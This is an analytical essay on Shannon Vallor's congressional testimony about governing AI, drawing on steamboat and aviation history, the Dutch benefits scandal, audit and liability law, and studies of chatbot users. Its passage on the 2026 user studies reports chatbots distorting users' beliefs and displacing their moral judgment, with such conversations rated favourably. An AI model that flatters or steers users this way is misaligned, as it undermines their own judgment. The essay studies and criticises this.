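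Later events fit her account of the companies' motives less well. She testified that AI leaders use existential risk to argue against regulation, which they claim would slow their work on safety. In September 2026 Dario Amodei called for a slowdown, and Altman, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind backed him. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Amodei proposed giving government the power to block risky training. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning regulation that serves the companies it is supposed to restrain. Vallor had warned about that too. Still, Altman had gone from writing that AI probably couldn't be stopped to backing a call to slow it down.

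### Would a healthier democracy have been safe?

Vallor's claim that a more confident democracy could have managed all the AI risks of 2023 is harder to accept, because a democracy's confidence doesn't keep machinery from failing. Around 1960, about three-quarters of Americans said they trusted the federal government most of the time. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. A government safety engineer later concluded that only one low-voltage switch had prevented a major catastrophe.

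Vallor could answer that a wiser public would have demanded better switches, or fewer bombs. Bengio makes a similar argument about AI. He separates the control problem, which is how to make an AI behave as people intend, from the political problem of coordination. Nobody yet knows how to solve the control problem for systems smarter than humans. But if people solved the coordination problem perfectly, he says, they wouldn't strictly need to solve the control problem, because they could refuse to run any experiment with a real chance of producing an uncontrolled AI.

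Perfect coordination would have to include every country and company, though, and they would have to recognize the dangerous experiment before running it. One healthy democracy can't guarantee either. Vallor's claim is reasonable for unfair hiring software and most of the other harms she had in mind in 2023, but it doesn't extend to a system that its own engineers can't control. Even if the engineers solved the control problem, citizens would still have to decide who gives it orders, which is the question she cares about most.

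### Evidence from people who use AI

Two studies from 2026 measured how chatbots affect their users' judgment. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) analyzed 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Sharma and McCain did the study at Anthropic, which makes Claude. To protect privacy, AI models read the transcripts and rated the risk that a conversation would distort the user's beliefs, replace the user's moral judgment or take over personal decisions. More than 95 percent of the models' ratings were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale.

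Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, a severe risk of distorted beliefs, appeared in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. The researchers found signs that users had actually adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048 percent of conversations and had acted against their own values in 0.018 percent. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The last two figures are probably underestimates, since few people return to a chatbot to report that they regret its advice.

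The risk was much higher in conversations where values matter most. About 8 percent of conversations on relationships and lifestyle carried at least a moderate risk, compared with less than 1 percent of those on software. In a separate set of conversations that users chose to rate, the risky ones received a thumbs-up more often than average. Training models to please people in the short term could therefore make the problem worse.

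Sharma and colleagues count people as disempowered if their beliefs become inaccurate, or if their judgments or actions depart from their own values. By that definition, someone who happily lets Claude settle every moral question, and gets answers that match her values, isn't disempowered. Vallor would consider this person clearly disempowered, because self-governance includes wanting to make one's own decisions.

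*Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026) reports a preregistered experiment with 200 American adults. Each person advised strangers on three real dilemmas, such as whether to take a better job in another city when a partner wants to stay, and filled in a questionnaire about values after each one. Before advising on the second dilemma, 150 of them discussed it with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, which was instructed not to recommend anything. The other 50 read a fixed text written by AI.

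People who had talked with a chatbot gave more weight to personal interests relative to social ones, mainly because they rated achievement and power higher. The shift relative to the readers was 0.31 to 0.43 points on a six-point scale, a small to medium effect (0.37 to 0.51 standard deviations). By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the difference had nearly disappeared. The researchers found no sign that people's value rankings had become more alike. The conversations took a few minutes longer than the reading, so extra time to think may explain part of the shift. Even so, a chatbot that recommended nothing briefly changed what people considered important, and how much they liked it did not predict the size of the change.

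Surveys come closer to Vallor's political claim. The Collective Intelligence Project's *2025 Global Dialogues Index*, based on more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, reports in its headline that 58 percent trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. The underlying figures seem to be those in Project Liberty's newsletter *Who do you trust more* (2025), where 58 percent trusted their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28 percent trusted elected officials to do so. These were separate questions. If the same people answered both, anywhere from 30 to 58 percent could have trusted the chatbot but not the officials.

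A more relevant question was whether AI could make better decisions on people's behalf than their government representatives. In one survey round of about 1,058 people, the Collective Intelligence Project found that 38 percent thought so. Its *A global snapshot of trust and AI* reports that agreement rose slightly in each round between March and August 2025. Part of the explanation must be people's low opinion of their politicians, which Vallor says had nothing to do with AI.

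Americans don't seem resigned to leaving decisions to AI or its makers. In October 2026, 64 percent said AI was developing too fast, according to Scripps News' *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (2026). Johnson (2026), in *How America's AI Trust Issues Could Impact the Midterms*, writes that most voters don't trust the heads of AI companies to decide in society's best interests. People can want AI to slow down and doubt that voters can slow it, but they still care who decides.

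These findings fall well short of establishing Vallor's claim about democratic confidence. A person can take bad relationship advice from Claude and still be confident that citizens should govern themselves. Researchers could test her claim by exposing randomly chosen people to talk of superhuman AI, or to automated decisions, and then asking how far they trust other voters and which public decisions they would hand over, but neither 2026 study did this.

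Story doubts that the confusion will last and expects people to adjust to language models as they did to photographs. Arthur Conan Doyle, the creator of Sherlock Holmes, believed in the Cottingley photographs, which two girls had faked with paper fairies, but the public eventually learned what a photograph can and can't prove. The Claude study shows little sign of a similar adjustment so far. Among the conversations that users rated, the share with at least a moderate risk appeared to rise between late 2024 and late 2025, though the mix of people giving ratings may have changed.

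Story's objection works better against the fear that people will mistake a chatbot for a wise friend than against the fear that institutions will stop exercising judgment. A benefits officer who understands what the software is may still follow its fraud score, because she would have to explain why she overrode it.

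## What did she ask Congress to do, and what has been done?

Vallor's three recommendations follow from her principle that people must be able to see any power over their basic liberties, have a say in it and hold it to account. Rights assessments they take part in would help them see that power and give them some say in it, audits would keep a check on it afterward, and redress would make companies and agencies answer for the harm it did. She doesn't make these connections explicit, but they explain why she asked for these measures rather than, say, requiring a license to build large models.

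She blamed lawmakers for the lack of such measures. In her written testimony, Vallor described corporations as creations of government charter that follow whatever incentives the law gives them. She therefore considered it pointless to argue with or shame them, and said lawmakers should change what companies stand to gain and lose. She said researchers had already built good tools for testing AI systems, but companies had little reason to use them, and several had cut their ethics and safety teams in 2022 and 2023. By comparison, she said, nobody would let Johnson & Johnson release a heart drug in "beta" without independent safety tests.

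The dog comparison is too kind to the companies, which, unlike dogs, can lobby against the rules that restrain them. In the same document, Vallor complains of corporations' "undue influence" on democracy. Still, rules built on incentives have the advantage of not depending on anyone's good character.

### The steamboat record

Vallor's main evidence that Congress can change incentives is the US government's regulation of steamboats. Her PhD student Bhargavi Ganesh had studied this history, and the two wrote a prize-winning paper about it with Stuart Anderson, a professor of informatics. In *CTMF PhD student receives Best Paper award at We Robot 2022 conference*, the Centre for Technomoral Futures says the paper argues that regulation takes trial and error and has to keep changing along with the technology.

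In 1824 a boiler explosion on the Aetna killed 13 people in New York harbor, but Congress passed no law then or after another disaster in 1830. Experts disagreed about why boilers exploded. One theory was that the water broke down into hydrogen and oxygen and the hydrogen blew up. The Treasury paid the Franklin Institute in Philadelphia to investigate. Its researchers destroyed test boilers in a quarry and proved the theory wrong.

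In July 1838, ten weeks after the Moselle exploded near Cincinnati and killed about 150 people, Congress finally required boiler inspections twice a year, but it didn't define a safe boiler. Local judges chose the inspectors, whose only income was the $5 that the boat's owner paid for each inspection. Congress tried again in 1852, requiring inspectors to test every boiler once a year with water at one and a half times its working pressure, and engineers and pilots to have licenses. The government now paid for the inspections.

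In *Bursting Boilers and the Federal Power Redux* (1994), Langlois, Denault and Kimenyi estimated yearly deaths and traffic on the western rivers. The totals are as follows.

| Boiler explosions on the western rivers | Explosions | Deaths | Deaths per billion miles traveled by passengers and crew |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1831–38, up to the first law | 63 | 735 | 246 |
| 1839–52, between the laws | 151 | 1,557 | 92 |
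| 1853–60, after the second law | 47 | 578 | 28 |

The death rate fell by more than 60 percent after the first law and by 70 percent after the second. But it would have fallen anyway, because boilers were improving. A new pump, for example, kept water flowing into the boiler while the boat was docked, which is when most explosions happened. After allowing for this trend, Langlois and colleagues found no effect of the 1838 law and a large effect of the 1852 law. Their projections imply that there would have been about 130 explosions between 1853 and 1860, rather than 47, if the earlier trend had continued. The ratio of projected to actual explosions fell from more than four to one in 1853 to less than two to one in 1860, so part of the law's effect was to bring forward safety improvements that engineers would have made later. Langlois and colleagues also suggest that government research may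 have improved safety more than regulation did.

Early reports of success were unreliable. In a letter printed in Scientific American's *The New Steamboat Law*, one of the law's backers wrote that not one passenger had died on the Mississippi and its tributaries in the first seven months of 1853. Explosions on the western rivers killed only 10 people that year, but 114 in 1854.

The law also did much less about other dangers. An inspector reported 474 steamboat deaths for 1860 to Scientific American. Explosions caused 80 and collisions caused 308, and nearly all of the collision deaths were on the Lady Elgin. In April 1865 the Sultana, with a badly patched boiler and more than 2,400 people aboard, exploded near Memphis and killed over 1,700. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* (2026), a law review article on lessons for AI, attributes the disaster to corruption and lax local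 enforcement of rules Congress had already passed. Congress put the inspectors under a central authority in 1871.

Vallor told the senators that the government took "bold, quick steps" from 1838. That is generous, since the first step was weak and the next came 14 years later, though she does say that the whole effort took decades. The record supports her claim that governments can learn to control a dangerous machine that experts don't fully understand. It also shows that the details of the laws matter, since both required inspections but only the one with a proper test and independent pay for inspectors clearly worked.

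### The safety of flying

Her aviation claim is right about the trend. Arnold Barnett, a statistician at MIT, estimates that the worldwide risk of dying on a commercial flight fell from about one in 350,000 boardings between 1968 and 1977 to one in 13.7 million between 2018 and 2022, a nearly 40-fold improvement. Regulation was only part of the reason, because engines, navigation and pilot training also improved. Issues in Science and Technology's *We Need New Rules for Self-Driving Cars* gives some of the credit to the National Transportation Safety Board, the federal agency that investigates plane crashes so that others can avoid the same mistakes.

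Vallor also credits "capping liability for responsible actors", but the history doesn't support this. A 1929 treaty limited what airlines owed passengers on international flights, but the limit protected nearly all airlines, whether or not they invested in safety. It didn't apply to ordinary domestic flights in the United States. Airlines began waiving the limit in the 1990s, and flying continued to get safer.

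### Is AI too different?

Johnson wasn't persuaded. When Vallor mentioned airplanes, he replied that "regulating transportation devices is completely different", and that so was regulating nuclear power or nuclear weapons. He said nobody could begin to grapple with a technology that learns and might become aware of itself. He then turned to college degrees and left soon afterward, so he missed her answer. In the transcript published by Adkins, she says a few minutes later that governments can't "cut and paste" the rules for aviation but don't need to, because they can adjust incentives and powers until they get the results they want, as they have before.

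Acemoglu partly agreed with both. He thought governments could regulate AI but that it would be "much harder" than regulating earlier technologies. He attributed the difficulty partly to the technology and partly to the industry's fixation on general intelligence, which makes it harder to see what else people could do with AI.

Johnson's objection is stronger than he made it sound. Adjusting the rules until they work requires failures that people notice and survive. Everyone on the dock notices when a boiler explodes, but an applicant rejected by a model may never learn that a model was involved. And if an AI system did something irreversible, Congress couldn't undo it by passing a better law 14 years later.

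AI can still be governed, but governments have to collect evidence of its harms, whereas boiler explosions were obvious. Vallor told Senator Maggie Hassan, a New Hampshire Democrat, that companies should report incidents as an early warning. Ganesh (2024), in *Policy Approaches for Building a Responsible Ecosystem*, suggests that a single government body record the harm AI does across all sectors. Currie, Schlagwein and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking technology regulation in the age of AI risks*, argue that AI's opacity and autonomy call for rules written specifically for it. Their argument fits Johnson's complaint and Vallor's answer to him equally well.

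Vallor still seems to think that people can decide where AI goes. Before a New York lecture in September 2025, she answered questions for a Fifth Avenue Presbyterian Church article, *The Future's Not Written* (2025), whose title fits the view she gave in her testimony.

### Assessments before use, and the Dutch scandal

She first recommended making developers assess a system's effect on fundamental rights before anyone uses it, with help from the people it would affect. She cited the Dutch childcare benefits scandal. Over more than a decade, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated tens of thousands of parents as fraudsters. From 2013 it used software that scored applications for risk and treated not having Dutch nationality as a reason for suspicion. Officials who checked the high-scoring files weren't told why the software had picked those files. When they found even a small mistake, the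 authority often demanded a whole year's benefits back, which could come to tens of thousands of euros. Families lost homes and jobs, and the government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

The Dutch government later published a template for such assessments, which Vallor recommends. Officials using it explain why they want an algorithm, what data and rules the algorithm will use, and how they will act on its output. They must then identify the rights the algorithm could infringe and decide whether a less harmful method would achieve the same purpose.

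Asking these questions about the benefits software would have exposed the use of nationality at once and shown that officials had no way to tell a good reason for suspicion from a bad one. But the demand for full repayment came from a harsh reading of the benefits law, which the country's highest administrative court upheld until 2019. Even with a perfectly fair algorithm, some families would have faced that demand over a missing signature. In 2017 Sandra Palmen, a legal adviser at the tax authority, told her superiors in a memo that it had treated parents wrongly and should compensate them. They didn't act on it, and an assessment would be just as ineffective if managers could ignore it.

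Europe and the United States have both adopted versions of the idea, but nothing suggests that Vallor prompted them to. The European Parliament backed rights assessments in June 2023, and the White House budget office published draft rules for federal agencies a week before she testified.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires public bodies, and some private firms such as banks that score borrowers, to assess high-risk systems before using them. Vallor wanted developers to do this work instead. The Act also doesn't require anyone to consult the people affected. The requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying it until as late as December 2027.

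President Trump revoked Biden's executive order on January 20, 2025. But the budget office's new rules, issued that April, still require agencies that use "high-impact" AI to test it first, write an impact assessment, monitor the system and give people a way to appeal. Agencies had a year to comply. The rules dropped the earlier duties to look for and reduce discrimination, and they let an agency's own chief AI officer waive the requirements.

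A later president can replace these rules as easily as Trump replaced Biden's. In 2024, Peters's committee approved the PREPARED for AI Act, which would have written similar duties into law for the AI that agencies buy and use. The full Senate didn't vote on it before that Congress ended.

### Who audits, and who pays?

Vallor wanted independent auditors to keep checking high-risk systems for as long as anyone uses them, because an assessment made before use can go out of date. For example, a fraud model may start making different mistakes when the benefit rules change or different people apply. The auditor could be a regulator, or a private body that follows set standards and answers to a regulator, as in financial services.

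The inspectors of 1838 show how this can fail. Boeing is a more recent example. Federal regulators had let the company's own employees do much of the safety certification of the 737 MAX, and two crashes then killed 346 people. Vallor mentions Boeing for a different purpose, to ask who would want the company to have had more freedom. Ganesh also warns governments against repeating past failures with audits and insurance. The Ada Lovelace Institute, which contributed to Vallor's recommendations, has since concluded from three older regulatory systems that AI regulators need independence, money and powers set out in law.

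Since July 2023, New York City had required employers to commission a yearly bias audit of their automated hiring tools and publish the results. Researchers who checked 391 employers some months later found audits from only 18. Many of the others may not have broken the rule, because the city let employers judge for themselves whether their software played a large enough part in hiring for the rule to apply. An employer could avoid the audit by deciding that its managers still made the hiring decisions, and outsiders could not check whether this was true.

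The EU's AI Act lets developers check their own compliance for most high-risk uses, including hiring and benefits, instead of requiring outside audits. In the United States, Senators John Hickenlooper and Shelley Moore Capito introduced a bill in 2024 to create voluntary audit standards. California's legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required yearly outside audits for developers of the largest models, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. A year later, he signed a law that requires large developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents, but does not require an outside audit.

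In November 2026, Amodei, the head of a leading AI company, proposed legislation for frontier laboratories that included mandatory risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators working inside the laboratories. His proposal is close to Vallor's second recommendation, but it focuses on the most capable models rather than the particular uses that concerned her. A model could pass every test for dangerous abilities and still do harm when a benefits office uses it to choose whom to investigate. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Conceptual Model to Guide AI Risk Governance Strategies* similarly argues that evaluating models can't by itself prevent harm in use.

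### Making someone pay

Butler asked Vallor why liability and redress mattered so much. She replied with the principle that the polluter pays, reasoning that a company that has to pay for cleanup will spend money to avoid polluting. She wanted people harmed by AI to have affordable ways to challenge decisions and get compensation.

When Peters later asked what one thing government should do, she again chose incentives. She wanted "clear and compelling penalties" for companies that innovate irresponsibly, and perhaps a cap on liability for those that invest in safety. Otherwise, she said, fear of AI's mistakes could leave innovation to powerful companies that can afford to get it wrong.

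The two parts of this answer can conflict. Suppose testing costs a company $2 million and cuts the chance of a $50 million harm from 10 percent to 4 percent. Testing is worth doing because it prevents $3 million of harm on average, but whether the company does it depends on how much of that harm it expects to pay for.

| Expected cost to the company, in millions of dollars (invented numbers) | If it tests | If it doesn't |
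|---|---|---|
| Victims always recover their losses | 4.0 | 5.0 |
| Victims recover their losses one time in ten | 2.2 | 0.5 |
| They always recover, but with a $10 million cap for every company | 2.4 | 1.0 |
| They always recover, with the cap only for companies that test | 2.4 | 5.0 |

Capping every company's liability makes carelessness cheaper than care. Vallor's cap, which would cover only careful companies, rewards testing more strongly than full liability does. But if a careful company's system still causes the harm, the victims are left with $40 million in uncompensated losses, which is hard to reconcile with making the polluter pay. Congress would need a compensation fund or compulsory insurance to cover those losses. Somebody would also have to decide what counts as careful, which again raises the question of auditors.

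The second row describes the steamboats. The 1838 law treated an explosion as evidence of the owner's negligence unless the owner could show otherwise, but Langlois and colleagues found that few victims sued, partly because many owners had no money to pay them. Congress dropped the provision in 1852 at the owners' urging, but inspections still improved safety. AI companies can usually pay, but their victims may not know that software harmed them or which company to blame. Ganesh adds that decisions tailored to each individual are harder to contest, and that open-source development makes it harder to trace a fault to its source in the supply chain.

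The EU has gone furthest in changing the law. Its new product liability directive, which member states must put into national law by December 9, 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts presume a defect when technical complexity makes one too hard to prove. It covers death, injury, damaged property and lost data, but not discrimination or a wrongly refused benefit. The Dutch parents could therefore have claimed little under it beyond any medically recognized psychological harm. The European Commission had proposed a separate directive on AI liability but withdrew it in 2025.

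Americans have mostly relied on older laws. Derek Mobley, a job applicant, sued the software company Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated against him. In 2025 a federal judge let his age discrimination claim under a 1967 law go forward on behalf of other applicants over 40. The same year another judge let Megan Garcia's suit against the chatbot company Character.AI over her son's suicide proceed, and treated the app as a product for some of her claims. These cases support Vallor's view that existing law often applies and that people fail to use it. But they took determined plaintiffs and good lawyers, the barrier she wanted Congress to lower. In September 2025 Hawley and Senator Dick Durbin, an Illinois Democrat, introduced a bill to let people sue AI developers under federal product liability law.

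Hu's one request was that Congress amend the Civil Rights Act of 1964 to cover discrimination by automated systems. Federal policy has since moved the other way. In April 2025 Trump ordered agencies to give low priority to cases based on a practice's unequal effects rather than on intent. Most complaints about biased software depend on unequal effects. Acemoglu asked for a federal agency, similar to the National Institutes of Health, to fund AI that helps workers and citizens. The Franklin Institute's boiler experiments are a small precedent for this.

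### The case for waiting

Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, has argued for "permissionless innovation" for more than a decade. He thinks people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that governments should deal with actual harm through existing law and the courts. In 2025 he argued before Congress for light regulation of AI. Internet Governance Project's *A Review of the Draft Report of the California Working Group* (2025) calls it a fallacy that regulators can foresee the problems of a complex technology early in its development. On this view, people who say that earlier rules would have prevented a disaster are relying on knowledge that nobody had at the time.

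There are historical examples on this side too. Britain's Red Flag Act of 1865 required someone to carry a red flag ahead of every self-propelled road vehicle and limited the vehicles to four miles an hour, or two in towns. Rules can also become outdated quickly. SB 1047 covered models that took more than a set amount of computing and cost over $100 million to train. *Boiler Wrecks, Tainted Meat, and Other Red Flags* cites a projection that the price of that much computing would fall from about $155 million in 2024 to $31 million by 2029, so the law would have stopped covering equally powerful models as they got cheaper. Acemoglu told the senators that Europe's privacy law may even have helped large companies, which can better afford to comply.

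These are good reasons to avoid fixed thresholds and paperwork that only large companies can manage, but weaker reasons to wait for harm before acting. Exploding steamboats had killed more than 2,000 Americans by 1838, according to Routledge's *Exploding Steamboats, Senate Debates, and Technical Reports*, and Congress had known about the problem for 14 years. Nobody needed foresight in 2013 to see that nationality was a poor sign of benefit fraud, either, but someone had to be required to check.

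### The driverless-car wager

Vallor made one partly testable prediction. She wrote that if the government required the responsible use of existing AI safety and ethics tools "tomorrow, across the AI ecosystem", the effects would appear sooner than safe driverless vehicles. Nobody imposed that requirement, so her prediction hasn't strictly been proven wrong.

Driverless cars arrived quickly, however. Researchers at Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, compared 56.7 million miles driven without a human at the wheel, up to January 2025, with human driving in the same cities. Waymo's cars had 85 percent fewer crashes involving serious injury. That is too few miles to compare the risk of death, since American drivers kill little more than one person per 100 million miles. Waymo also had to recall its software in December 2025 because its cars had passed stopped school buses. But for passengers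 in a few cities, a driverless car was probably safer than a human driver within 15 months of the hearing.

Her mandate might have shown results that fast, as the 1852 steamboat law did. Explosions on the western rivers fell from 16 in 1852 to 5 in 1853, the law's first year in force. New York's audit law produced far fewer visible results in its first months. Waymo's cars also had the kind of oversight she wanted for the rest of AI. The company had to report crashes to federal regulators and needed state permits to operate in California, which had suspended the permits of its rival Cruise two weeks before Vallor testified.
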